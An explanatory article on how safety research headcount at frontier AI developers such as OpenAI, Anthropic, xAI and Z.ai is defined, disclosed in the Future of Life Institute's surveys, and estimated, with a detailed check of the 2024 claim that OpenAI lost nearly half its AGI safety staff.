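# Estimates of safety research headcount at frontier AI developers

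## What does a safety headcount count, and who produces the numbers?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The usual Western examples are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI; Chinese examples include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Most of them employ some people to keep the models from causing harm, and a safety headcount is the number of those people on a given date. Outsiders usually compare it with the size of the whole workforce to gauge roughly how much effort a company puts into the dangers of its own product. In a Bloomberg column of 18 March, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gave a rough estimate for four developers combined. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's online digest of the column, gives the estimate as about 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000,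 but does not define what the 373 do.

Safety headcount figures are scarce, mainly because a company's staffing is a private matter and rivals would like to know how it deploys its researchers. US securities law requires little disclosure. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their "human capital resources, including the number of persons employed", to the extent that this is material to an understanding of the business (rule text reproduced in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.100*). According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026), they must also report any workforce measures they focus on in managing the business, so they have to disclose a count of safety staff only if it is one of those measures.

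More developers are coming under this rule. According to *AI*, a commentator's newsletter post (Parekh, 2026), xAI's parent, SpaceX, went public in June 2026 and OpenAI may follow in 2027. Anthropic filed for its own listing on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). A listing should give outsiders a firmer figure for total staff, but not necessarily for safety staff. The rule doesn't ensure even a total for Google DeepMind, because it covers the business of its listed parent, Alphabet, as a whole.

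A developer willing to publish a safety headcount would still have to decide whom to count, because there is no common definition of a safety researcher. No licence or degree identifies one, and job titles are a poor guide, since a "research engineer" may study deception in models or make them faster.

### Where the boundary falls

The boundary of a count is the rule for who qualifies as safety staff. The table below lists the boundaries in use, roughly from narrow to wide, and each row includes the rows above it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A safety framework is a published document in which a company names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions it would then take.

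| Boundary | Work it adds | A typical task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment research | Research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend | Train a small model to deceive on purpose, then study whether further training removes the habit |
| AGI safety | Other work on severe or long-term risks from very capable AI | Design a monitor that would catch a model sabotaging the code it writes |
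| Frontier safety | Testing models for dangerous capabilities and applying the safety framework | Test whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon |
| Product safety | Work on present-day misuse and harm | Build a classifier, a program that screens users' requests and blocks the harmful ones |
| Security, policy and governance | Protecting the company's systems, dealing with lawmakers, and overseeing its own decisions | Keep thieves from copying a model; brief legislators on a draft law; run the committee that reviews a release |

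Alignment research is the narrowest of these fields, but people who count staff seldom count only alignment researchers. The narrowest category in common use is "AGI safety staff", which also includes colleagues who, for instance, plan how to contain a model whose goals have turned out wrong.

Real organisations do not divide themselves along these lines. The survey form for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI developers from a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risk, shows how hard it is to define the boundary. The form asks about teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research" and gives examples such as supervising models on tasks that people find hard to check, testing for dangerous capabilities, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model's network. The list ends in "etc.", so it does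 not settle which other teams count. The form then asks each company to separate immediate product safety from forward-looking research. Taken together, its questions cover the table down to the fourth row and leave out policy and governance.

The form lists reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of product safety. This training method adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. Developers use it to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, but also to make it helpful and pleasant. A company that interpreted this example broadly could therefore count much of the staff who build its main product.

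The split between product safety and long-term research is also hard to apply. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey, xAI described one team as doing both forward-looking research and jailbreak prevention, which means stopping users from tricking a model out of its safeguards. Any boundary between the second and fourth rows would split that team. Anthropic's answer a year later named groups for alignment science, interpretability, "frontier red team" (which probes new models for dangerous abilities) and safeguards. These groups span the top four rows, and the company listed them all as AI safety research.

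A hypothetical company with 1,000 employees could truthfully report a safety headcount of 20, 60 or 150, depending on which roles it counts. Twenty employees work on AGI safety, including twelve in alignment research. The total rises to 60 with the ten who test models for dangerous capabilities and run the safety framework, and the thirty who build classifiers, repair jailbreaks and enforce the rules for users. It reaches 150 with the ninety who work in security, policy and governance.

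The safety-to-total ratio, which is safety staff divided by a chosen total, is then 2%, 6% or 15%. The choice of total also affects the ratio. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 employees are technical staff, meaning researchers and engineers rather than sales, legal, operations and other employees. If the 20 AGI safety people are all technical, they make up 2% of the company and 5% of its technical staff. A critic could accurately quote 2% and a press officer 15% for the same company.

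### People, hours and dates

Two people who agree on the boundary can still count different things. A headcount is the number of people in a group on a given date. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is the labour of one person working full time, so two half-time people make one FTE. If four of the invented company's 20 AGI safety staff work half time, the headcount is 20 and the labour is 18 FTE.

That difference is small. People outside the team can create a larger one. Suppose ten engineers in the group that trains the company's models each spend two days of a five-day week on alignment experiments. They add nothing to the size of the safety team, but they add ten to the number of people who do the work and 4 FTE to the labour. The company now has an AGI safety team of 20, 30 people who do AGI safety work, and 22 FTE of effort, all on the same day and inside the same boundary. Safety staff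 can also do other work, as when a safety team spends a month helping to release a product.

Reporting a single number requires a convention for people who divide their time. The usual one is the primary-team rule, which counts each person once, under the team they mainly belong to. The Future of Life Institute uses this rule in its form, where it asks companies for the approximate number of full-time-equivalent technical staff in each safety team and tells them to count each individual only once. This stops a company from entering one researcher under three teams, but it also leaves out the ten part-time engineers, and it may count a safety researcher who spends half her week on product work as one full safety researcher. Because the form combines a measure of labour with an instruction about counting people, two companies could follow it in good faith and report different things. One might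 take "full-time equivalent" to mean contracted hours, and the other might take it to mean hours spent on safety.

Estimates can also be confusing because a headcount is taken on a single day, while hires and departures are counted over a period. Suppose the AGI safety team has 20 members on 1 January, loses 12 of them during the year and hires 14 people, which leaves 22 on 31 December. One newspaper could correctly report that 60% of the January team left, and another that the team grew by 10%. In total, 34 people belonged to the team at some point in the year, and an estimate based on names from that year's research papers is likely to be pulled above 22 towards 34.

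Some people who leave a safety team keep doing safety research. If twelve people leave and five of them continue the same experiments in another group at the company, the company has seven fewer people doing safety research, not twelve. In the extreme case, a company dissolves a safety team and spreads its members among other groups. The team's headcount falls to zero, but an outsider can infer almost nothing from that about how many of them still do safety research. Finding out requires the members' names or a source inside the company.

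### Who produces the numbers

Safety headcount figures come from company statements, survey answers, remarks by team leads, accounts by former employees, journalists' tallies and outsiders' counts. The people who produce them have different levels of access to information inside the company, and each group has its own reasons to prefer a large or small number.

Only the company itself can draw on its complete payroll for a headcount, but it also gains from looking careful, partly because that helps it recruit. Lazzaro (2024), writing in Fortune after a run of departures and revelations at OpenAI, suggested that distrust of that company might be helping rivals such as Anthropic to attract researchers. Anthropic also presents its legal form to investors as consistent with its commitment to AI safety in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that offers its shares to the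 public. Such a company has reason to define safety work broadly if it publishes a number. It also has reason not to publish one, since a small share of safety staff would embarrass it and a precise figure would inform competitors.

Survey answers come from the same internal records, but an outsider writes the question, so the companies at least have a common definition to work from. The Future of Life Institute counts engagement with its survey as one of the 37 indicators on which it grades developers, which gives a company a reason to return the form but less reason to disclose staff numbers. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, told the institute in 2025 that this information was confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that four of the nine companies in the 2026 edition did not answer the survey at all.

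The lead of a safety team knows who is on it and who really spends their days on the work. A lead's remark, often a reply to a question under a blog post, is therefore among the better evidence for the size of a single team. It is much weaker evidence for the whole company, because a lead may have only a loose idea of who does what on other teams. Leads may also have an incentive to describe their team as growing, because that attracts applicants. And a lead may decide on the spot whom to count, so remarks made a year apart may not cover the same group.

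Former employees had the same inside view until they left, and after that they depend on friends for information. Those who speak in public often have a case to make. For example, *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon announced in September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Such a motive affects who comes forward, since people who left content have less reason to talk about staffing, but it does not make a number wrong.

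Contracts further reduce the number of potential witnesses. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from speaking ill of the company. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a partisan forum post hostile to Anthropic, reports that Anthropic put concealed clauses of this sort into severance agreements and backed off only after critics attacked a similar practice at OpenAI. If the post is right, silence from former staff is weak evidence that they had nothing to report.

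Journalists can call people at several companies and compare their answers, which gives them a broader view than any insider has. But they can't inspect a payroll, and they need a striking figure for their article. Olson used the estimate in an opinion column to argue that spending on safety is negligible compared with spending on more powerful systems. Any tally across companies also lacks a consistent definition of safety staff if one developer's figure comes from a team lead who counted only AGI safety and another's comes from a press office that included product safety.

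The remaining counts come from outsiders, who use team pages, author lists and professional profiles. They can publish their lists for others to correct, an advantage that none of the insiders' figures has. But they see only people who leave public traces, so they will probably miss an engineer who maintains classifiers and never writes a paper, or a researcher who works on safety two days a week. Many of these outsiders belong to the AI safety community, where a low total supports the argument that the field needs more money and recruits.

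## What do developers answer when they are asked for the number?

The Future of Life Institute has asked developers how many people they employ on safety for all four editions of its AI Safety Index (December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026). Developers returned 15 forms in all. Only four give the size of a safety team, and those came from xAI and Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have never given the institute a number.

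### The question

The institute has kept the same wording since July 2025. For each team that focuses "primarily" on technical safety research, a company enters the name, describes the mission and gives the "technical FTEs", which cover researchers and research engineers. The Future of Life Institute lists six topics that qualify. Three of them are scalable oversight (supervising models on hard-to-check tasks), dangerous capability evaluations and mechanistic interpretability. The other three are:

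- AI control, or measures that keep a model from doing damage even if its goals are wrong
- alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend
- risk modelling, which works out how a model could come to cause serious harm

The word "primarily" applies to teams rather than individuals. If an interpretability team of 30 spends a third of its time on product work, all 30 people still count, and under the primary-team rule they are counted only in that team. Programme managers and policy specialists are not counted because they are not technical staff.

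The form is less clear about whether a company should include a team that works only on product safety. All six topics are research topics, which suggests leaving such a team out, but the form also has a separate label for product safety, which suggests including it. xAI and Z.ai have both included such teams.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) used a longer survey of 85 questions, which also asked for numbers. Companies had to give the size of each safety team in FTE technical staff, but more kinds of work counted as safety. The institute's examples included alignment, red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) and trust and safety (enforcing rules on users). The survey did not instruct companies to count each person only once. A separate question asked roughly what percentage of technical staff worked on a safety team.

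That percentage would have given outsiders a safety-to-total ratio directly. The Future of Life Institute dropped the question in 2025, when it cut the survey to 34 questions. It says it wanted a shorter survey focused on areas where the industry discloses too little, such as whistleblowing and outside testing.

### The answers

The table shows how each developer responded on team size. The December 2024 answers are to the older, wider question. "No form" means the company did not return the survey, and a dash means the edition did not cover the company.

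| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | No team yet | 3 FTEs, plus 1 in product safety | Blank | No form |
| Zhipu AI / Z.ai | 50 people, 48 of them in content security | "Company confidential" | 20–30 across three teams | "10+" in one team |
| OpenAI | Declined to take part | Areas of work, no number | Team names, no number | Team names, no number |
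| Anthropic | Sent links | No form | Team names, no number | Team names, no number |
| Google DeepMind | Sent links | No form | Blank | Blank |
| Meta | Sent links | No form | No form | Team names, no number |
| DeepSeek | – | No form | No form | No form |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | No form | No form |
| Mistral (France) | – | – | – | No form |

The answers are a little older than the reports they appear in. Companies had from 28 May to 17 June 2025 to complete the first of the shorter surveys. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the next two editions on 8 November 2025 and 3 June 2026.

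xAI's respondent wrote in 2024 that the company did not have a safety team yet "but interviews starting". By June 2025 xAI reported three FTEs in a team it called "AI Safety Engineer" and one in "Product Safety", so four in total. Because the first team also worked on jailbreak prevention and classifiers, xAI had at most three FTEs of forward-looking safety research, and probably fewer. In the December 2025 edition, xAI's cell for this question is empty, although the company answered the questions around it. Some of those answers were unflattering: asked whether it had a plan to keep AGI controllable and safe, it replied "No".

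OpenAI has given more detail each time, but never a number. In July 2025 it wrote one sentence about multiple teams working on safety, alignment, evaluations, trustworthiness and governance. For the December 2025 edition it told the Future of Life Institute the names of two leaders, Johannes Heidecke for Safety Systems and Mia Glaese for Alignment, and listed seven "subteams and projects". In July 2026 it added an eighth, Preparedness. Anthropic listed the same four groups in both later editions, followed by "and more". Meta returned the form for the first time in 2026. It named a "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team", which could be one team or three, and an AI security team.

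Google DeepMind returned the last two surveys but left this question blank both times. In December 2025 it seems to have skipped the whole section on safety practices. In July 2026 it was more selective, answering some of the neighbouring questions, including one on whether it had fully implemented its safety framework.

Two blanks in a row probably mean that Google DeepMind did not respond, but there is a small chance that the institute lost an answer, because its 2026 table has at least one misplaced entry. For the question just before the one on teams, the cell under OpenAI repeats Google DeepMind's answer, which is about Google's own Gemini 3.1 Pro.

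Five of nine companies returned the survey in 2026, up from two of six in 2024. Cumming (2025), in the institute's press release for the December 2025 edition, called the participation of five leading companies "a win for transparency". Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios in July 2026 that the higher turnout "shows that they care". But in each edition, only one company gave a team size.

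Z.ai, a Chinese company, has answered most often. It has given three team sizes, more than all the American developers combined. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless warns that its index may treat Chinese developers unfairly, because the index rewards information-sharing, which the institute considers far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have never returned the form.

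### Why Zhipu's number kept changing

Zhipu's three figures (50 people, 20–30, and little more than ten) each cover a different set of teams, so they don't show that headcount fell.

The 50 people in Zhipu's 2024 answer made up what the company called its Information Security Center. One monitored the company's networks, one handled regulatory compliance, and 48 worked on "content security". Zhipu did not define that term for the Future of Life Institute, but elsewhere in the survey it listed its content-security targets, which included a "leakage rate of 0.02%" for less serious content and no public notice from regulators. Most of the 48 therefore probably worked on keeping forbidden material out of the model's answers. This is product safety, which fits the wide boundary of the 2024 survey much better than it would fit a question about teams that focus on safety research.

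Zhipu also entered 50 when the institute asked how many cybersecurity experts it had in February 2024. These look like the same people, although by Zhipu's breakdown only two of them worked on network security or compliance. The institute prints only one answer, "5%", to its question about the share of technical staff on a safety team. It is almost certainly Zhipu's, since xAI had no safety team. If the 50 people are that 5%, Zhipu had about 1,000 technical staff. However, some of the 48 who did other work may have been reviewers rather than engineers, in which case the calculation fails.

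A year later, the 20–30 FTEs covered an evaluation team, a safety team and a post-training team. In post-training, developers shape how a model behaves after it has learned from a large amount of text, for instance with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This work serves usefulness as well as safety. Zhipu declined to describe the teams' missions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 20–30 was safety work.

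The "10+" of July 2026 covers only the Safety Center, which builds classifiers and prevents jailbreaks. Z.ai did not mention evaluation or post-training this time. Suppose, for illustration, that the company had 12 people in safety, 6 in evaluation and 8 in post-training throughout. It could truthfully have answered "20–30" for all 26 in December and "10+" for the 12 in July, without anyone leaving. The "10+" also has no upper limit, so the safety team could have grown.

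The same figures could hide a real cut, such as the safety team shrinking from 20 people to 11. The primary-team rule doesn't prevent this, because the company decides which teams to list. To detect a change, an outsider would need a separate figure for each team in both years. The institute asks for this, but Zhipu did not supply it in December 2025.

The answers also do not show that Z.ai had stopped doing longer-term safety work by 2026. Z.ai described its only listed team as working on immediate product safety, but in the same edition the Future of Life Institute credited the company with "some proactive safety research built into products". The people who do that research may be on a team that Z.ai did not list.

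### What a missing number can tell an outsider

When a company leaves the number out, readers can conclude only that it did not give this figure to an organisation that would publish it. A company's naming its teams is some evidence that they exist, though the Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies tell it and assumes that their official reports are truthful. The institute also acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

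A developer that gives no number does not necessarily have fewer safety staff than one that does, even though a company with an impressive figure would presumably want to publicize it. In the survey, xAI disclosed a total of four FTEs, a very unflattering figure for a frontier developer. Anthropic has never given a number, although the institute credited it in July 2025 with "world-leading alignment research". Two companies are too few to establish a broader pattern.

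A list of teams doesn't provide a headcount either. OpenAI's list gained one entry, Preparedness, between the last two editions, but Preparedness probably existed before then, since OpenAI had published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The list also mixes subteams with projects, so the same researcher could work on several entries.

After xAI failed to return the 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute wrote that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at the company. This describes the evidence and does not establish that xAI employs nobody on safety. In July 2025 the institute advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". That judgement must rest on other sources, because OpenAI's survey answer neither confirms nor refutes it.

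Zhipu is the only company that has explained why it withheld this particular number, citing confidentiality in July 2025. Anthropic gave a more general reason in 2024, when its contact suggested that the institute would find answers to many of the questions in public documents. Anthropic linked to its safety policy, Senate testimony, research pages and similar material, but did not describe any of them as a source for staff numbers. OpenAI gave no reason that year.

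The survey's instructions also make it easy to withhold a number. In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute told companies they could skip any question that was difficult or inconvenient to answer. It asked them not to share confidential information and said it planned to publish every response in full. A company that treats its staffing as confidential followed those instructions by leaving the number out.

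Companies that leave the number out also get full credit in the index for taking part. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute lowered a company's transparency grade by one step if it did not engage with the survey. In July 2025 the institute recorded "Survey response submitted" for OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu, although only xAI had given a team size.

Other explanations are inference. Besides fearing that the number would inform rivals or make it look careless, a company may worry about setting a baseline. If it published a figure of 80 and later one of 60, the drop would make news even if the company had only moved 20 people to a team with another name. It may also expect the institute to interpret its answer unfavourably. Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several members of its panel share those concerns. Mistral complained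 to Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models openly, but did not give this as its reason for not responding.

Some companies may not have a number they could defend. Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company, and the institute has urged it to improve coordination between its safety team and Google's policy team. Whoever fills in the institute's form for DeepMind would have to decide which Google employees to count. A large company would probably need several departments to agree on a figure. At a small company, the answer may depend on one person. When the institute asked xAI in 2024 whether it had an internal audit team, the respondent replied, "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings". Someone in that position can count a safety team from memory.

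A refusal may also be temporary. Zhipu gave a detailed breakdown in 2024, called the matter confidential in mid-2025, and gave a range a few months later.

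## Did OpenAI lose half of its AGI safety staff in 2024?

OpenAI has never given the Future of Life Institute a number. The figure that news outlets repeated most in 2024 came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, who said that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 were left (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, Fortune, 26 August 2024). His count is fairly well supported, because the press had named fifteen people who had left by then. But it covers only departures from one small group, and Kokotajlo gave no figure for new hires. If OpenAI hired enough replacements, it could have ended the year with as many AGI safety staff as before.

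### The two teams and how they ended

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) named Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, as the team's leaders. OpenAI also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The first members came from the earlier alignment team and other parts of the company, so the launch was largely a reorganisation.

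A few weeks later, in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike put the team's size at "about 20-ish people" and thought it might reach 30 by the end of the year. It probably did, since Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that about 25 people were still on the team when OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, and at least five members had left by then.

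The first of those losses is hard to date. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and Kahn's sources said he had no part in directing the team after that. A headcount would include him until he resigned in May 2024, about six months after he stopped working with the team.

William Saunders resigned from Superalignment in February 2024. Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe followed in April. Both worked on OpenAI's governance team, according to the law and national security site Lawfare. By mid-May OpenAI had also dismissed two Superalignment researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* lists these five and Superalignment's two leaders, drawing on reporting by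 Vox.

Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations on 14 May (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). OpenAI dissolved the team that week. It told the remaining members that it was reassigning them within the company, so the dissolution itself did not remove anyone from the payroll.

A second team, AGI Readiness, advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world could manage AI as capable as people. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced on 23 October that he was leaving and that OpenAI would disband the team. According to his message to colleagues, reproduced in Obsolete's *End of an Era*, the economists, until recently a sub-team of AGI Readiness, moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the others joined various teams. Some projects went to Mission Alignment, a team that Joshua Achiam was then building. That team was also small, with seven employees when OpenAI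 later broke it up, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

Rosie Campbell, a member of the AGI Readiness team, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said that members of both dissolved teams had the chance to find other jobs at the company, but that she saw none with the work she wanted to do, and left. She also told the jury that about half of her team left rather than take another job at OpenAI. Brundage did not say how many people were on the team, so that share can't be converted into a headcount.

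### Whom Kokotajlo counted

Goldman describes the group as staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, so her figures cover AGI safety and exclude product safety. The group lost 14 of its 30 people, or 47%, which explains the "nearly half" in her headline.

Both numbers are approximate. If "about 30" means 28 to 32 and "about 16" means 15 to 17, the loss was between 39% and 53%.

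The article does not list the 30, so it is unclear whether Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, counted himself. It is also unclear whether he included the whole governance team, only the colleagues who thought mainly about AGI, or none of them. The starting date is vague too. He spoke of a slow and steady exodus in 2024, which suggests a baseline around the start of the year, but he might have meant the group as it stood when he left in April.

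He was in a good position to know the first number, because he had joined OpenAI in 2022 and could probably count the 30 specialists from memory after two years among them. He relied on others for the second number, because more than half of the named departures came after his own. But he had friends still working on AGI safety at the company, and many of the exits were public.

Kokotajlo was also campaigning on AI safety, and a striking number of departures was useful to that campaign. He had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left, at a cost he put at 85% or more of his family's net worth. In the week before Goldman's article, he and Saunders wrote to a California state senator to criticise OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, an AI safety bill about to come to a final vote. The non-disparagement agreements also discouraged other leavers from speaking, so the people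 best placed to correct him had a financial reason to keep quiet.

OpenAI did not dispute Kokotajlo's count, though it had the records to correct him if he was wrong. It gave no comment before publication. A day later, Fortune added a statement from a spokesperson, who defended the company's safety record and welcomed rigorous debate about risk but did not offer another count. This is only weak support for Kokotajlo, since a correction would have required OpenAI to publish its own headcount.

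### Do the named departures add up to 14?

Goldman names eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike. None of them is among the seven named in The Decoder, so the two articles together name fifteen. The first seven rows of the table list The Decoder's names, and the last eight list Goldman's. "Not given" means the press reports did not state the person's team.

| Name | When they left | Team or role |
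| --- | --- | --- |
| William Saunders | February 2024 | Superalignment |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | By mid-May 2024 (dismissed) | Superalignment |
| Pavel Izmailov | By mid-May 2024 (dismissed) | Superalignment |
| Cullen O'Keefe | April 2024 | Governance |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Governance |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | Superalignment, co-leader |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Superalignment, co-leader |
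| Collin Burns | By 26 August 2024 | Superalignment |
| Jeffrey Wu | July 2024 | Not given |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | Co-founder; took over from Leike |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | By 26 August 2024 | Not given |
| Jonathan Uesato | By 26 August 2024 | Not given |
| Steven Bills | By 26 August 2024 | Not given |
| Yuri Burda | By 26 August 2024 | Not given |
| Todor Markov | By 26 August 2024 | Not given |

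The 15 names are one more than the loss of 14, but the word "about" easily covers that difference. The counts would match if Kokotajlo left himself out, or if his starting figure dates from after Saunders resigned in February. Excluding both governance researchers brings the total to 13. Someone whom neither article names may also have left. Kahn wrote on 21 May that OpenAI had lost at least six safety researchers besides Sutskever and Leike, and The Decoder's list has only five.

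Goldman's eight names don't fully confirm the count, because she may have got them from Kokotajlo himself. At least some of them are easy to check. Schulman and Bills both went to Anthropic, and Wu criticised OpenAI's plans to become a for-profit company in remarks to Vox that September.

A list of departures also cannot show whether Kokotajlo's starting figure of 30 AGI safety staff is right. If there had been 40, the same 14 departures would be a loss of 35%. The size of the Superalignment team is the best check on the starting figure, and it suggests that 30 was slightly low. The team had 25 people in mid-May and five others had already left, which makes 30 without counting Kokotajlo, O'Keefe or anyone from AGI Readiness.

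Kokotajlo's figure of 16 looks low for the same reason. If all eight of Goldman's later leavers came from the 25 people still on Superalignment in May, 17 remained. Brundage and Campbell were also still at OpenAI in August, which makes at least 19. With 19 people remaining and 15 gone, the loss is 44%, and it is smaller still if some of the eight had never belonged to Superalignment. Kokotajlo may instead have counted the people he considered serious about AGI risk, whatever team they were on. Either way, "nearly half" is a fair description of the loss.

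AGI safety staff also left at a much higher rate than the rest of the company. For Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low*, a data firm looked up the 702 employees listed on a public copy of the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. Only 41 of them (6%) had left by September 2024.

That sample is biased towards people who stayed, since employees who supported Altman were presumably happier at his company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* found that Leike, Aschenbrenner, Saunders, Kokotajlo and O'Keefe were all missing from the same copy of the letter. But this bias can't explain the gap. OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time, so 68 were not on the list. If all 68 had also left, the total would be 109 departures out of 770, or 14%. Public profiles are often out of date, so the true figure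 may be somewhat higher, but it is very unlikely to approach 47%.

### Leaving, moving and hiring

Kokotajlo's figure counts only people who left the company, whether they resigned or were fired. His remark that people were "individually giving up" therefore does not describe everyone on the list. OpenAI had fired two of them, and Sutskever said that he was leaving for a project that was personally meaningful to him and that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he could not speak to everyone's reasons.

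People who moved to another team inside OpenAI are not among the 14. Goldman reported that some former Superalignment staff joined teams where they could continue similar projects, and these people belong among the 16. It is less clear how Kokotajlo would have counted a colleague who stayed at OpenAI but stopped working on AGI safety. "About 16 left" could mean 16 people still employed there or 16 still working on AGI safety, and the second group may have been smaller.

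Aleksander Madry's case shows that internal moves are hard to classify. He was head of preparedness, the team that tracked catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models, until the company gave him a job on AI reasoning in July 2024. NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns* notes that OpenAI said he would still do core safety work, while Obsolete describes the move as his removal from a senior safety role. He stayed at OpenAI, so he is not one of the missing 14, but under the primary-team rule he would probably drop out of a safety headcount.

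The figure does not count new hires. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in autumn 2024, so the AGI safety group almost certainly became a smaller share of the company, though not necessarily smaller in absolute terms. Suppose that four of the 16 people who stayed moved to product work and that OpenAI hired eight new AGI safety researchers in the same period. The group would then have 20 members. Although 14 of its original 30 members would have left OpenAI, its headcount would have fallen by only a third. Press reports from 2024 do not give the actual number of hires.

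New staff might not have made up for the loss. By the end of August, Superalignment's two leaders had left, as had Schulman, who had taken over from Leike. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to win computing power for the team. They also said the team never got anything close to the promised 20%, and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. So even at full size, the team could do less research than would be expected from its headcount.

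More staff left after Kokotajlo's interview. If both Brundage and Campbell were among the 16 he counted as remaining, their departures left 14 of the original 30, a loss of 53%. Other members of AGI Readiness also left. "About half" is therefore probably accurate for the share of people working on AGI safety at the start of 2024 who left during the year. The change in the total number of AGI safety staff between January and December is unknown.

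### How the count changed in retelling

Obsolete wrote in October that, according to Fortune, "more than half" of the employees focused on AGI safety had left, but Fortune had written "nearly half". The higher figure may have become accurate by the end of the year, but Kokotajlo did not report it in August.

Dropping "AGI" from the claim is a more serious error. In September 2024, Fortune (2024) itself restated the claim as half of the company's AI safety staff. A month later, Meyer (2024) wrote in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that it "had become clear" by August that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had gone. This version neither limits the count to AGI safety staff nor attributes it to Kokotajlo, so one former employee's estimate reads like an established fact. Sherwood News refers in one place to half of the entire safety research team, but gives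 the original claim correctly later in the same article.

The wider claim, that OpenAI lost half of all its safety staff, is almost certainly false. Leike told AXRP that the work of aligning OpenAI's current models had spread to many other teams and involved "probably more than a hundred people or even hundreds". Much of that work made ChatGPT a better product, and not everyone who did it would count as safety staff. But adding 100 of them to Kokotajlo's figure of 30 gives a total of 130, so the 14 departures in his count would be 11% of the group, and half would be 65 people.

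Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* wrongly assigns all 14 departures to Superalignment and describes the other 16 people as the rest of that team. OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment three months earlier, so it had no members in August. The article also calls Kokotajlo a former member, but he had worked in governance. Most of the people who left probably did come from Superalignment, but press reports link only six of the fifteen to it by name.

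### OpenAI's account of the changes

When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, it told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to meet its safety goals (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit*, 2024). Less than two weeks later, it set up a Safety and Security Committee, whose first task was to review OpenAI's safeguards over 90 days and make recommendations to the board (Fortune, 28 May 2024). The committee provides oversight, and creating it did not add researchers.

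The company also had safety staff whom Kokotajlo did not count. When it announced Superalignment in 2023, OpenAI said the team's work would add to existing efforts to make current models safer and address misuse, bias and disinformation. *Jan Leike* (Booth, 2024), a TIME profile, describes Superalignment as one of three safety teams at the company. The preparedness team continued after Madry's move. Goldman acknowledged in her original article that other people at OpenAI worked on the safety of its current models, which most retellings left out.

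These groups are good evidence against the claim that OpenAI lost half of its safety staff, but much weaker evidence against Kokotajlo's complaint, which was about research on systems that do not exist yet. He said that people focused on AGI safety and preparedness were "being increasingly marginalized". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, partly confirmed the change of direction in their reply to Leike's resignation. According to Kahn's summary, they planned to put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe. Under that plan, a researcher who moved from Superalignment to another team might still be counted as safety staff but do quite different work.

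Brundage was more positive about the company. He left mainly because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and he wrote that he was excited to see OpenAI "continue to ramp up investment in safety culture and processes".

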